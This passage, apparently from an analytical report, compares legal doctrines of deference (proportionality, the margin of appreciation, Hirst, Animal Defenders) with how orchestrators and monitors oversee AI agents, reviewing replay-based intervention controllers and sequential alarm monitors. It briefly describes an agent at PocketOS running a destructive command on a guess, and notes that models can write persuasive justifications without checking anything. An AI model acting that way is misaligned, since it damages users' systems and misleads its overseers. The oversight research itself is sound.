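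Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, gives a different reply in *Proportionality* (2012). He says a court should compare the benefit a measure adds over a milder alternative with the additional harm it does, rather than compare security or health as a whole with liberty as a whole. The court should weigh both differences by how much they matter to society. Barak's court did this in the *Beit Sourik* case of 2004, about a section of the barrier between Israel and the West Bank. The judges accepted the army's view that its route was safer, but found that the small additional security did not justify the much greater harm to the villagers.

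Barak's method also covers a case that the necessity test misses, where the milder measure works almost as well. Suppose that over 100 runs an orchestrator can terminate every deployment agent that looks suspicious, which prevents 10 failed installations but loses 300 minutes of work. Or it can hold the suspicious commands for a check, which prevents 9 failures and loses 50 minutes. Termination passes the necessity test because holding prevents fewer failures. But termination prevents only one more failure than holding and loses another 250 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if a failed installation is worse than losing 250 minutes of work.

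In this example both sides are measured in minutes, so Scalia's objection is weak. It is much stronger when the orchestrator must choose between postponing a change and cancelling discount codes that customers already hold. Estimates of the delay and the number of annoyed customers would help, but the shop's owner should decide how much the customers' goodwill is worth.

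## Hirst and Animal Defenders: when a supervising court defers

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg reviews decisions that national parliaments, governments and courts have already made. It belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, and enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects rights such as free expression and free elections. Because states act first, the court must decide how closely to check what they did, whereas EU subsidiarity concerns which level should make a law.

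Anyone who thinks a state has broken the Convention must first try that country's own courts. They can then apply to Strasbourg within four months of the final national decision. The Court checks whether the outcome is compatible with the Convention, rather than rehearing the case as a court of appeal would. It allows states some room for judgment, called the margin of appreciation, and within it accepts choices that its judges might not have made themselves.

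### The schoolbook case

The classic reason for the margin comes from *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976). In 1971 the British publisher Richard Handyside was about to release *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a reference book for teenagers, translated from Danish, when the police seized hundreds of copies. English courts convicted him under the obscenity laws and ordered the books destroyed, partly because one passage told children not to feel guilty about things their parents might disapprove of, such as smoking cannabis.

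The Strasbourg court found, by thirteen votes to one, that this did not breach his freedom of expression. It reasoned that European countries had no common view of morals, and that national authorities, being in "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", were usually better placed than an international judge to say what the protection of morals required. The book circulated freely in most member states, but the Court did not think this proved the English judges wrong.

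The British government wanted the Court to check only that the English courts had acted reasonably, in good faith and within their margin. The Court refused, saying that its supervision would be illusory if it looked at national decisions in isolation. It therefore also considered the book and Handyside's evidence, and it kept the final ruling for itself.

The argument from local knowledge resembles the case for letting the coding agent decide how the expiry function should work. The argument is weaker when the local body has an interest in the answer, as Parliament did in both later British cases. Its members had made rules about who could vote for them and who could advertise about politics.

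### The ban on prisoners voting

John Hirst pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 1980 and received a life sentence. By 1994 he had served the part of it meant as punishment, but he stayed in prison because the Parole Board considered him dangerous. British law barred almost all convicted prisoners from voting. The rule dated in substance from 1870 and drew on the medieval idea that a felon suffered "civic death".

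In *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), the Court's Grand Chamber, seventeen judges who hear its most important cases, found by twelve votes to five that the ban breached the right to free elections. The majority accepted that states have wide discretion over electoral rules. They also accepted the government's aims of preventing crime and encouraging civic responsibility, although ministers had mainly defended the ban at home as an extra punishment.

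The majority objected that the ban was too broad. It covered about 48,000 prisoners, whatever their crime and whether they were serving a day or life. Offenders given community sentences kept the vote. The judges called the law "a blunt instrument" and held that such a general and automatic restriction on so important a right fell outside any acceptable margin.

They also found no evidence that Parliament had ever weighed the competing interests. A cross-party conference had unanimously recommended the ban in 1968, and Parliament had implicitly kept it in 2000 when it gave the vote to prisoners awaiting trial. But its members had held no "substantive debate" on whether the ban was still justified. The English judges who heard Hirst's case had not assessed the ban's proportionality either, because they thought they should defer to Parliament on that question. The gift-voucher page in the online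 shop could go unchecked in the same way if the orchestrator assumes that the testing agent has checked it and the testing agent assumes that the coding agent has.

The five dissenters replied that it was not the Court's role to prescribe how legislatures do their work. They also found it hard to see whom a state could bar from voting if it could not bar someone serving life for manslaughter. The majority answered that the law directly affected Hirst, and that the Court did not have to guess whether a narrower law would have barred him too. One dissenter, Jean-Paul Costa, complained that the majority had affirmed a wide margin in theory and then left the state none. Even two judges who voted against the ban, Françoise Tulkens and Vladimiro Zagrebelsky, called the assessment of parliamentary debates "difficult and slippery terrain". They would have relied only on the lack of any rational reason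 for taking away people's vote because they are in prison.

The Court left the United Kingdom to choose a new rule. As the European Court of Human Rights recounts in a later judgment, the government began consulting in December 2006 and suggested in 2009 that some prisoners should get the vote. In February 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. In December 2017 the Council of Europe accepted a compromise that affected about a hundred prisoners. Graham (2025), in *Hora v the United Kingdom*, describes the 2005 ruling as one the Court's critics particularly dislike. An orchestrator can usually enforce its decision at once, so it has less need for the overruled agent's agreement, but a mistaken override also takes effect at once.

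### The ban on political advertising

In 2005 the campaign group Animal Defenders International wanted to show a 20-second television advertisement against keeping and exhibiting primates. It opened with a girl in chains in an animal's cage and ended with a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that cleared advertisements for broadcast refused it because British law banned paid political advertising on radio and television, and the group's aims were mainly political. The ban applied all year, to campaign groups as well as parties.

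The group had a strong precedent. In 2001 the Strasbourg court had ruled against Switzerland over a very similar ban, also in a case about an animal-protection advertisement. But in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the Grand Chamber upheld the British ban by nine votes to eight.

The majority began by allowing the state only a narrow margin of discretion, because the Convention leaves little scope for restricting debate on matters of public interest. They gave "considerable weight" to the work of Parliament and the British courts. A committee on party funding had visited five countries and endorsed the ban in 1998. After the Swiss ruling, several parliamentary and expert bodies examined whether the ban could survive it. The government considered limiting the ban to political parties or to election periods, and concluded that neither would work. It also told Parliament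 that it could not declare the bill compatible with the Convention, the only time it had made such a statement under the Human Rights Act. The bill passed without a dissenting vote. The High Court and the House of Lords, then the highest British court, examined the ban's proportionality in detail and upheld it.

The ban was meant to stop wealthy groups from buying influence over public debate. The Strasbourg majority thought it reasonable to fear that, under a narrower ban, rich organisations would hide behind specially created campaign groups, or set up many of them to get round spending limits. Deciding case by case which groups could advertise might also be arbitrary. Animal Defenders could still use newspapers, posters and the internet, and could take part in broadcast discussions.

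Five of the dissenters accused the majority of a double standard, because the Court now treated the same kind of ban as unnecessary in Switzerland but necessary in Britain. They accepted that a thorough debate could help the Court understand why a country needed a restriction. But they argued that a parliament's conclusion might still breach the Convention however carefully it had acted, and that the Court had to apply its usual standards.

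The other three dissenters, led by Tulkens, doubted that the examination had been so good. The British authorities had dismissed milder rules as difficult to apply, but only in general terms, and the government could not cite any expert report on whether such rules would work. Tulkens also noted that a company was free to use animals in its advertisements, while a group that opposed this was not allowed to buy an advertisement in reply.

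### What widens or narrows the margin

| | *Hirst* | *Animal Defenders* |
|---|---|---|
| Right at stake | Voting | Speech on matters of public interest |
| Margin at the outset | Wide | Narrow |
| Practice in other states | At most 13 barred all prisoners | No common approach, but a possible trend away from broad bans |
| Parliament's examination | No substantive debate | Several inquiries, with alternatives considered |
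| National courts | Left proportionality to Parliament | Examined proportionality at two levels |
| What remained possible | No vote until release | Other media and unpaid broadcasts |
| Result | Breach, 12–5 | No breach, 9–8 |

The state lost *Hirst* despite a supposedly wide margin and won *Animal Defenders* despite a supposedly narrow one. The initial margin evidently matters less than what the judges find afterwards. Lucius Caflisch, who voted with the majority in *Hirst*, thought a "wide" margin meant little beyond some leeway, and that it would be clearer to say restrictions must be reasonable.

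The importance of a right generally narrows the margin, while disagreement among states widens it. But how much states disagree depends on how one counts. In the government's survey for *Hirst*, 18 countries let all prisoners vote, 13 let none vote and 12 had partial restrictions. The majority of judges noted that fewer than half of the countries had a total ban, while the dissenters noted that most had some restriction. Both were right, and the judges could not tell from the figures alone which comparison mattered.

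The best evidence that the quality of the examination mattered comes from Sir Nicolas Bratza, the British judge, who sat in both cases. He voted against the ban on prisoner voting and for the ban on political advertising. In *Animal Defenders*, he contrasted Parliament's "exceptionally detailed examination" of political advertising with its failure to debate prisoner voting before the *Hirst* judgment.

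It is unclear whether a proper debate would have saved the prisoner ban. The Court's main objection was that the ban was indiscriminate, and a debate would not have changed that. The advertising ban was narrower in one important respect, because it left other ways to campaign, while a prisoner has no other way to vote. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of good process, and the second was decided by a majority of one. Legal scholar Tom Lewis also points out that *Animal Defenders* departed from the Court's recent rulings on political advertising, so a change of approach between 2005 and 2013 may partly explain the different outcomes.

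### Whether good process earns deference

A careful procedure can still produce a bad decision, and a body that expects a review may follow one just to satisfy the reviewer. Britain's Parliament had a conflict of interest over political advertising, because the ban kept campaign groups off the air while the main parties received free broadcasts. Animal Defenders argued that this was a reason for the Court to give Parliament less leeway. The government answered that an unregulated market would suit established politicians even better. That may be true, but a unanimous vote is weaker evidence when everyone voting belongs to the group that may benefit.

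The majority was also rather generous in summarising the inquiries. It said the expert bodies regarded the ban as proportionate, but in 2002 Parliament's human rights committee had thought a total ban likely to fail in Strasbourg and had urged the government to look for a version compatible with the Convention. The committee did later accept the government's reasons for keeping the ban.

One reply is that process is evidence about a decision, and evidence can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose 30 of every 100 decisions are unjustified, and that careful examination comes before 80% of the justified decisions but only 40% of the unjustified ones. A supervisor who sees careful examination is then looking at one of 56 justified decisions or one of 12 unjustified ones. The chance that the decision is unjustified has fallen from 30% to about 18%. But if bodies learn to stage the examination,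 so that it comes before 80% of both kinds, the chance stays at 30% and the supervisor has learned nothing. (All these figures are invented.)

The useful signs are therefore those that a body with a weak case would find hard to produce. Such a body could much more easily produce a polished statement of reasons. A good example of a useful sign is the British government's admission that it could not confirm the bill was compatible with human rights law, which gave opponents an argument. Parliament's human rights committee also heard from a law professor who called the ban's effect on charities such as Amnesty "monstrous".

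Another reply is that the Court looked at more than process, since it also checked how much the ban covered, what alternatives existed and what the group could still do. A supervisor can examine a careful decision less closely but still examine it. It is hard to decide how much less closely, and *Animal Defenders* would have gone the other way if one judge in the majority had voted differently.

A language model can easily write a persuasive justification whether or not it has checked anything. This is one reason for a checker to ignore an agent's stated reasons, as Claude Code's auto mode does. The record of what the agent did is harder to fake, and an overseer can use it to see whether the agent looked for the right answer, even without knowing that answer. At PocketOS, an overseer could have searched the trajectory, the sequence of the agent's steps, for any attempt to find out which environment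 the volume belonged to. The agent later said it had guessed.

By this analogy, an orchestrator could defer more to a coding agent that has run the relevant tests and tried an alternative, provided the orchestrator can see the results and not just the agent's report of them. The orchestrator should still hold any irreversible action until it has been checked separately.

### Protocol 15 and the evidence on deference

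States that wanted the Court to intervene less tried to write the principle into the Convention. Protocol No. 15, adopted in 2013 and in force since 1 August 2021, added a sentence to the preamble affirming that states have the primary responsibility for securing Convention rights and "enjoy a margin of appreciation", subject to the Court's supervision. According to ECHR Blog's *Blog Symposium on Protocol 15 ECHR* (2021), many of the Court's critics hoped this would make it leave enough room for national decisions. The protocol's official explanation, however, described the sentence as consistent with the doctrine the Court had already developed.

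The Council of Europe has since looked for an effect in 26,775 judgments from 2000 to 2024. According to its *Draft CDDH report on the first effects of Protocol No. 15* (2025), which uses data collected by the law professor Mikael Rask Madsen, about 3,776 of them, or 14%, explicitly mention subsidiarity or the margin of appreciation. Such references became more common from 2010, peaked in 2014 and 2015, and declined from 2020. The new sentence in the preamble appears in only about 23 judgments and 7 decisions.

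The decline in references does not show that the Court has become less deferential. The draft report suggests that the principle may have become so familiar that judges no longer spell it out, and that the prospect of the protocol may have influenced them before it took effect. Counting references can't test either explanation. In *Hirst*, the Court discussed the margin at length and ruled against the state, yet the case counts as a reference just as *Animal Defenders* does. Measuring deference would require comparing how often states won similar cases before and after the change.

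The draft report finds that the core of the Court's review has not changed since 2021. Where national courts have applied the Convention's standards carefully and weighed the interests on both sides, the Court needs "strong reasons" to replace their view with its own. It expects more of national courts where its own case law is settled and easy to apply. It has also ruled against states whose courts gave too little detail in their reasons.

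## Replay experiments: when intervening is worth more than letting the agent continue

Researchers who test AI agents in simulated environments can estimate how a run would have gone without an intervention, because they can return it to an earlier point and try each option from there. Zhang and colleagues used this method to measure how much an overseer loses by intervening whenever an agent seems likely to fail.

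### Two runs with the same risk

The intervention advantage is the expected result of intervening minus the expected result of letting the agent continue:

intervention advantage = *Q*(intervene) − *Q*(continue)

*Q* is the average value of an option from the current point on, minus its costs. A risk score estimates how likely the agent is to fail if it continues, so it helps estimate *Q*(continue) but gives no direct information about *Q*(intervene).

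Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two runs that both have a risk score of 0.82. A stronger agent could rescue run A, while run B is lost whoever takes over. In their main experiments, a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing the task to a stronger agent costs 0.05. Suppose a handover would succeed 90% of the time in run A and 10% of the time in run B. (These two percentages are invented, and the example ignores a small cost for each step.)

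| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 | 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 |
| Hand over | 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.10 − 0.90 − 0.05 = −0.85 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention advantage | 1.39 | −0.21 |
| Best option | Hand over | Quit |

No threshold on the risk score can produce both of these decisions, because the two scores are equal. A positive intervention advantage doesn't always justify intervening either. If a handover would succeed 30% of the time, it would be worth −0.45, which is better than continuing but worse than quitting. When quitting is possible, the overseer has to compare the values of continuing, handing over, and quitting.

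Quitting ranks above failing in this scheme because a failure is assumed to do harm beyond the wasted effort. In the online shop, the coding agent would quit by reporting the job as unfinished, and it would fail by handing over a faulty edit as if it were complete.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula and points out that equally risky runs can also differ in how easily someone could correct a mistake.

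Letting an agent continue can still be a reasonable option after it makes an error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated websites and office software. The agents corrected 725 of them, about 52%, without help, often within a few steps. An agent built on GPT-5 corrected 33% of its errors on web tasks, while the best of three agents working in browser and desktop applications corrected 66%. These figures count corrected errors, not completed tasks. The study also observed agents without intervening, so it can't show whether help would have been quicker.

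### Replaying a run from the same point

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments in ALFWorld, the simulated household chores that the Writer researchers also used. The agents ran on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had up to 20 steps per task.

The researchers recorded ordinary runs, picked points in them, and replayed the actions up to each point, discarding any replay that differed from the original. From each point, they tried both letting the agent carry on to the end and handing the task to an expert planner built into ALFWorld. Quitting had a fixed value of zero.

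They used these results to train a controller, a program that decides whether to continue, hand over or quit. When in use, the controller bases this decision on 26 features of the run so far, such as the number of steps taken, the type of action the agent has proposed and the agent's stated confidence. It does not try out the options first.

They measure a controller's mistakes by regret, which is the value of the best option minus the value of the option the controller chose, averaged over all the test points. In run A, quitting would have a regret of 0.75 and continuing 1.39. A perfect score is zero, but even an ideal controller would probably not reach it, because its choice is compared with whichever option turned out best, and that depends partly on luck.

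To find the cause of the regret, Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the same 26 features and changed only what it predicted. The main test used two points per task, and another used six spread across each run.

| What the predictor learned to estimate | Regret, main test | Regret, six points per run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
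| The value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether a handover will succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The intervention advantage | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| The value of handing over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| The values of continuing and handing over, separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Training the controller to predict the value of handing over, rather than failure, cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The controller had the same information about the run in both cases, so the improvement came from changing what it learned to predict.

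The intervention advantage did slightly worse than the value of handing over because it is only the difference between the values of handing over and continuing, which can't show when to quit. An advantage of 0.1 could mean that handing over is worth 0.8 and continuing 0.7, or that handing over is worth −0.7 and continuing −0.8. The value of handing over worked well by itself because the planner was so capable that when it couldn't finish a task, the agent usually couldn't either.

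That shortcut depends on the planner. When Zhang and colleagues made it stop after two or three steps, predicting the value of handing over led to more regret than predicting failure (0.316 against 0.232 with two steps). Estimating both values separately still reduced regret, to 0.106. These tests were small, but they suggest that an orchestrator with a weak correction needs to estimate both what the agent would achieve alone and what the correction would achieve.

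Intervening was the best option at 46% of the points with a failure score above 0.7, and quitting was best at 48%. The two kinds of points were mixed together along the scale, so raising the threshold would not have separated them.

Better calibration doesn't solve this. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated the agents' stated confidence, calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret from using the confidence scores stayed at 0.318. The calibration rescaled the scores but left the runs in the same order, so any threshold on the new scale selects the same runs as some threshold on the old one.

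The researchers ran each option only once, so some of the "best" options might have been lucky. They repeated the options five times at 72 of the points, and the best option changed at only three, so luck explains little of the result.

### Three hundred new tasks

The built-in planner is unusually good at rescuing tasks, so Zhang and colleagues also tested handovers to GPT-5.4, which then had to finish the task. They trained the controllers on replays with handovers to GPT-5.4, then ran them without further training on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. After each step, a controller could let the agent continue, hand the task to GPT-5.4 or quit.

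| Policy | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.39 |
| Decide by failure risk | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.15 |
| Decide by the predicted value of each option | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.02 |

The controller trained on the value of each option handed tasks to GPT-5.4 less often than the risk-based controller did. It succeeded more often than both the risk-based controller and a policy of handing over every task. Presumably the small agents solved some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed, and the controller let them continue on enough of those.

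The best controller's average value was only 0.03 higher than the −0.01 that quitting every task after one step would have scored, and Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for that gap. The gap is small partly because the penalty for failure is heavy. If a failed task were worth 0 instead of −1, the same results would give the best controller about 0.29, the risk-based controller and always handing over about 0.21 each, and quitting after one step still −0.01. The penalty therefore affects whether the tasks were worth attempting, but not how the two controllers rank.

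The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better moments to hand over and how much from better decisions about when to quit. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing a controller that can only continue or quit, and giving the controllers a fixed number of handovers.

### Where the gains were small

On other benchmarks, the controller trained on the value of each option had less of an advantage over one that relied on failure risk:

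| Benchmark | Intervention | Regret, by failure risk | Regret, by option values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Expert planner takes over | 0.506 | 0.110 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated science tasks) | Expert supplies the next three actions | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Same model works out the answer again | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | Same model works out the answer again | 0.436 | 0.417 |

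The HotpotQA difference could be chance. The gains may be small because a model checking its own answer rarely fixes a wrong one, so the timing of the check matters little. To test this, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the second attempt always gave the correct answer. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, but the gain on HotpotQA rose only from 0.043 to 0.052. This is consistent with the intervention being weak on GSM8K and the failure score already being fairly adequate on HotpotQA.

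The researchers treat this comparison cautiously because, if an intervention always works, an accurate failure probability is enough to decide whether to intervene. The intervention then has the same value in every run, and only the risk of continuing varies. With their scoring, intervening would be right whenever the probability of failure exceeded 1 in 15. A risk score is inadequate when the intervention rescues only some failing runs.

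Corrections from the same model also did poorly in ALFWorld. In a small pilot with eight starting points for each method, asking the model to reflect or make a new plan succeeded in at most three cases, and did better than letting it continue in at most one. An orchestrator that uses the same model as its subagents may therefore add little by telling one of them to think again.

### Work that cannot be replayed

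Replay requires an environment that the researcher can restore exactly. ALFWorld is a text game, so repeating the same commands leads to the same room with the same objects. The online shop's program could run in a test copy, but nobody can return customers to the moment before they read an email. The controller also learns only about the interventions tried in the replays.

Coding is a promising middle case. *RippleCP* (2026) describes checkpoints for coding agents that took an average of about 4 seconds to save and 10 seconds to restore. They preserve the files and what the agent can see, but not running processes or open tool sessions, so a test server running before the checkpoint would not restart by itself. *Planarian* (2026) goes further with a system that can save, restore and branch local and remote environments.

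*DoVer* (2025) applies replay to teams of agents. It guesses which step caused a run to fail, edits the orchestrator's plan or message at that step, and reruns the team from there. If the team now succeeds, the guess gains support. But each edit produces only one new run, so a success could be luck.

The extra running time is manageable in simulations. Executing both continuation and handover took about twice as long as continuation alone in ALFWorld, and the finished controller needed 1.4 milliseconds per decision. In a test with four options, Zhang and colleagues executed only the quarter of the extra branches where the predictions were least certain, and kept 92% of the improvement. Testing points in the middle of a run takes longer because the replay has to reach them first. Collecting the data for each repetition of the six-point test took between 4 and 17 hours.

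Determining whether restarts help on real programming tasks may take far more data than researchers usually have. Jain and Vedam studied restarts on 19 programming problems and found an apparent gain of 2.3 percentage points for one model, but it came from a single failing attempt on one problem. For another model, the same restart rule lowered the success rate by about 42 points. They also compared continuing with restarting at particular points on particular problems, and none of the 103 comparisons had enough data to meet their standard for an answer.

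### Accumulating evidence before intervening

An orchestrator also has to decide how many warning signs justify stopping an agent. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at 10% of the steps in sound runs. If the steps are independent, a sound run of 50 steps has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one alarm. An orchestrator that stopped agents at the first alarm would stop nearly all sound runs of that length.

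Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, combine the alarms from a whole run into one running total of evidence, and intervene only when it reaches a limit. The evidence starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

*e*^(*λX*) / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀*e*^*λ*)

*X* is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm at that step and 0 otherwise. The reference level *p*₀ is the highest alarm rate expected in a sound run, and *λ* sets how much an alarm counts compared with a step without one. The limit is 1/*α*, where *α* is the tolerated rate of false interventions.

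With the illustrative values *p*₀ = 0.1, *e*^*λ* = 3 and *α* = 0.05, the denominator is 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An alarm multiplies the evidence by 3/1.2 = 2.5, and a silent step multiplies it by 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Three alarms in a row bring the evidence to 15.6, which is below the limit of 1/0.05 = 20. A fourth brings it to 39.1, so the overseer intervenes.

The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at every step that the monitor will raise an alarm. If alarms come at exactly the reference rate of 10%, the bet is fair, since 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.83 is about 1. Suppose many such gamblers play, and each stops on reaching 20. If more than one in 20 got there, their average money would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false intervention is therefore at most 5%, however long the run lasts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026)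 gives the same limit and names the result behind it, Ville's inequality.

In a failing run with alarms at 40% of steps, the evidence would typically reach the limit of 20 after about 12 steps. A quiet start delays the response. After ten steps without an alarm, the evidence has fallen to 0.16, and it then takes six alarms in a row to reach the limit. The method suits an agent that gradually gets stuck, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single command did the damage.

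The 5% guarantee also assumes that sound runs stay at or below the reference rate. If a share *ε*₀ of them exceed it, the limit on false interventions becomes *α* + *ε*₀. With *α* at 5% and one sound run in ten above the reference rate, the limit would be 15%.

An earlier method, *E-valuator* (2025), uses similar statistics to turn any existing checker's scores into a stopping rule. Chen and colleagues also use the statistics to choose the alarms. Their program searches for combinations of simple conditions that occur much more persistently in failing runs than in successful ones, so a person can read the overseer's rules.

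### Stopping programming agents early

Chen and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, with an agent running on the small model Ministral 3 8B. They used 180 runs to learn the monitor's seven rules and 120 to test them. One rule raised an alarm if the agent had made at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps, and another if it had made fewer than three edits up to eight steps earlier.

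Many successful runs also met these conditions, so the researchers set the reference rate at 0.78. With *λ* at about 0.328, each alarm multiplied the evidence by only 1.07, while a step without an alarm multiplied it by 0.77, enough to cancel about four alarms. They chose *α* = 0.01, which set the limit at 100, and did not allow a run to be stopped before step 50. A run with an alarm at every step reached the limit at step 73.

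| | Would have succeeded | Would have failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| Left to continue | 19 | 69 | 88 |
| Total | 22 | 98 | 120 |

The monitor wrongly flagged 3 of the 22 successful runs, a false-positive rate of 13.64%, compared with 2.94% in the runs used for learning. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The monitor caught 29.59% of the failing runs and saved 34.46% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

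Among the runs the monitor left alone, 21.59% succeeded, up from 18.33% without the monitor. But the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19, because stopping an agent can't rescue a failing run. With the monitor, the agent solved about 32% more tasks per token, so stopping makes sense for an operator who can use the saved tokens on a long queue of similar tasks. An operator who needs as many of these 120 faults fixed as possible would do better without the monitor, unless the saved tokens are used for second attempts that succeed.

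The monitor's choices were only modestly better than chance. Most runs were going to fail, so stopping 32 at random would have caught about 26 failures on average, compared with the monitor's 29. A random choice would have caught 29 or more about one time in ten.

Two of the stopped runs show why the rules couldn't do better. In one, the agent kept trying to replace text that was not in the file, and the run would have failed. In the other, the agent had already changed the setting that needed changing, and the run would have succeeded. Both had an alarm at every step, so their evidence was identical and the monitor stopped them both at step 73. Accumulating more evidence would not have separated them, because they differed in what the agents had done to the code, which none of the rules detected.

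Chen and colleagues state that their guarantees cover how often the overseer intervenes, and that the effect of intervening depends on the application. Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for intervening to be worthwhile. In *RESCUE*, one robot monitor caught 88% of failures but raised false alarms in 7.25% of sound runs, above its 5% target. Stopping and resetting the robot was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate was below 1.01%.

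A less disruptive or more effective intervention can justify more false alarms. Wang and colleagues compared false-alarm limits of 10% and 25% when a restarted agent could reuse its earlier edits. Raising the limit to 25% increased the stronger agent's success rate from 69.8% to 71.8%, but it gave a weaker agent no further gain and used slightly more computing. The limit should therefore be set by testing the intervention on each agent.

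Replay could provide that measurement. Chen and colleagues let the user decide which past runs count as needing intervention, and in their test they used the runs that failed. An operator could instead mark the runs that a particular correction improved in replay. The evidence would then build up only when that correction was likely to help. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this combination.

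## Agent teams with a central checker

The overseers in the replay experiments dealt with one agent at a time, but an orchestrator with several agents under it can also compare their results. Reid and colleagues describe an invented factory where a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and a purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000. The purchasing agent has no other figure to check against, but an orchestrator that also had last year's sales could spot the error. Another agent could also spot it if the agents could question each other. An orchestrator's value therefore depends on how much it adds to what the agents could do without it.

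### Five arrangements of the same models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- One agent does the whole task.
- Three independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Three agents debate their findings over three rounds, with nobody in charge.
- An orchestrator directs three agents and checks their results over up to five rounds.
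- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested 260 combinations across six benchmarks. The table gives average success rates for three of the arrangements.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Team with orchestrator | Orchestrator against single agent, in points |
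|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 35% | 55% | 63% | +28 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 0 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52% | 44% | 51% | −2 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% | −7 |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | −29 |

The finance questions divide well among agents. One can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study its operations. The orchestrator then combines what they find. But the independent team gained 20 points without an orchestrator, so most of the 28-point gain came from using three agents.

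The steps in a PlanCraft task have to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. The orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

The debating team is the best test of what the orchestrator contributes, because its agents check each other without one. It scored 61% on Finance Agent and 49% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below the team with an orchestrator. It did better than that team on Workbench (66%), BrowseComp-Plus (35%) and PlanCraft (33%). On these benchmarks, then, agents could do most of the checking themselves.

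Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as equal, but their settings allowed a single agent 10 steps and the three agents under an orchestrator up to 45 in total. Some of the gain on finance may come from the extra steps. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, so the small differences in their results are weak evidence.

Coordination helps less when a single agent already does well, and the gains run out at a success rate of about 45%. This finding held up best in the researchers' statistical checks, but it is only a rule of thumb, because the orchestrator also made results worse on Terminal-Bench, where single agents solved 34%. Three later models fit the pattern on BrowseComp-Plus, where an orchestrator raised GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. For each model, the formula that Kim and colleagues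 had fitted to the earlier results wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best.

### Which errors the orchestrator catches

An orchestrator that sees every agent's work can notice when two results contradict each other or when one agent has ignored what another found. The error rates in the study fit this explanation:

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Debate | Orchestrator |
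|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Failures of coordination | none | none | 3.2% | 1.8% |

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times, compared with a single agent. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the records of the runs. They can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often, because single agents already failed more than half the tasks. The figures are hard to interpret, since the independent teams score highest although they had no coordination that could fail.

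Kim and colleagues also compared failure rates directly and found that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. After they controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict success. The study is evidence that an orchestrator catches some errors, but not that it makes a team four times as reliable.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simpler model of the benefit. Suppose three agents each do one part of a task, each part has a 10% chance of being wrong, and any remaining error spoils the result. Without a check, the team fails 1 − 0.9³, or about 27% of the time. If an orchestrator catches and corrects 70% of the errors, each part has a 3% chance of staying wrong, and the team fails 1 − 0.97³, or about 9% of the time. (The percentages are invented.)

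The model assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Agents with the same weaknesses may produce wrong results that agree, so the orchestrator has no contradiction to find.

### A verifier that errs in both directions

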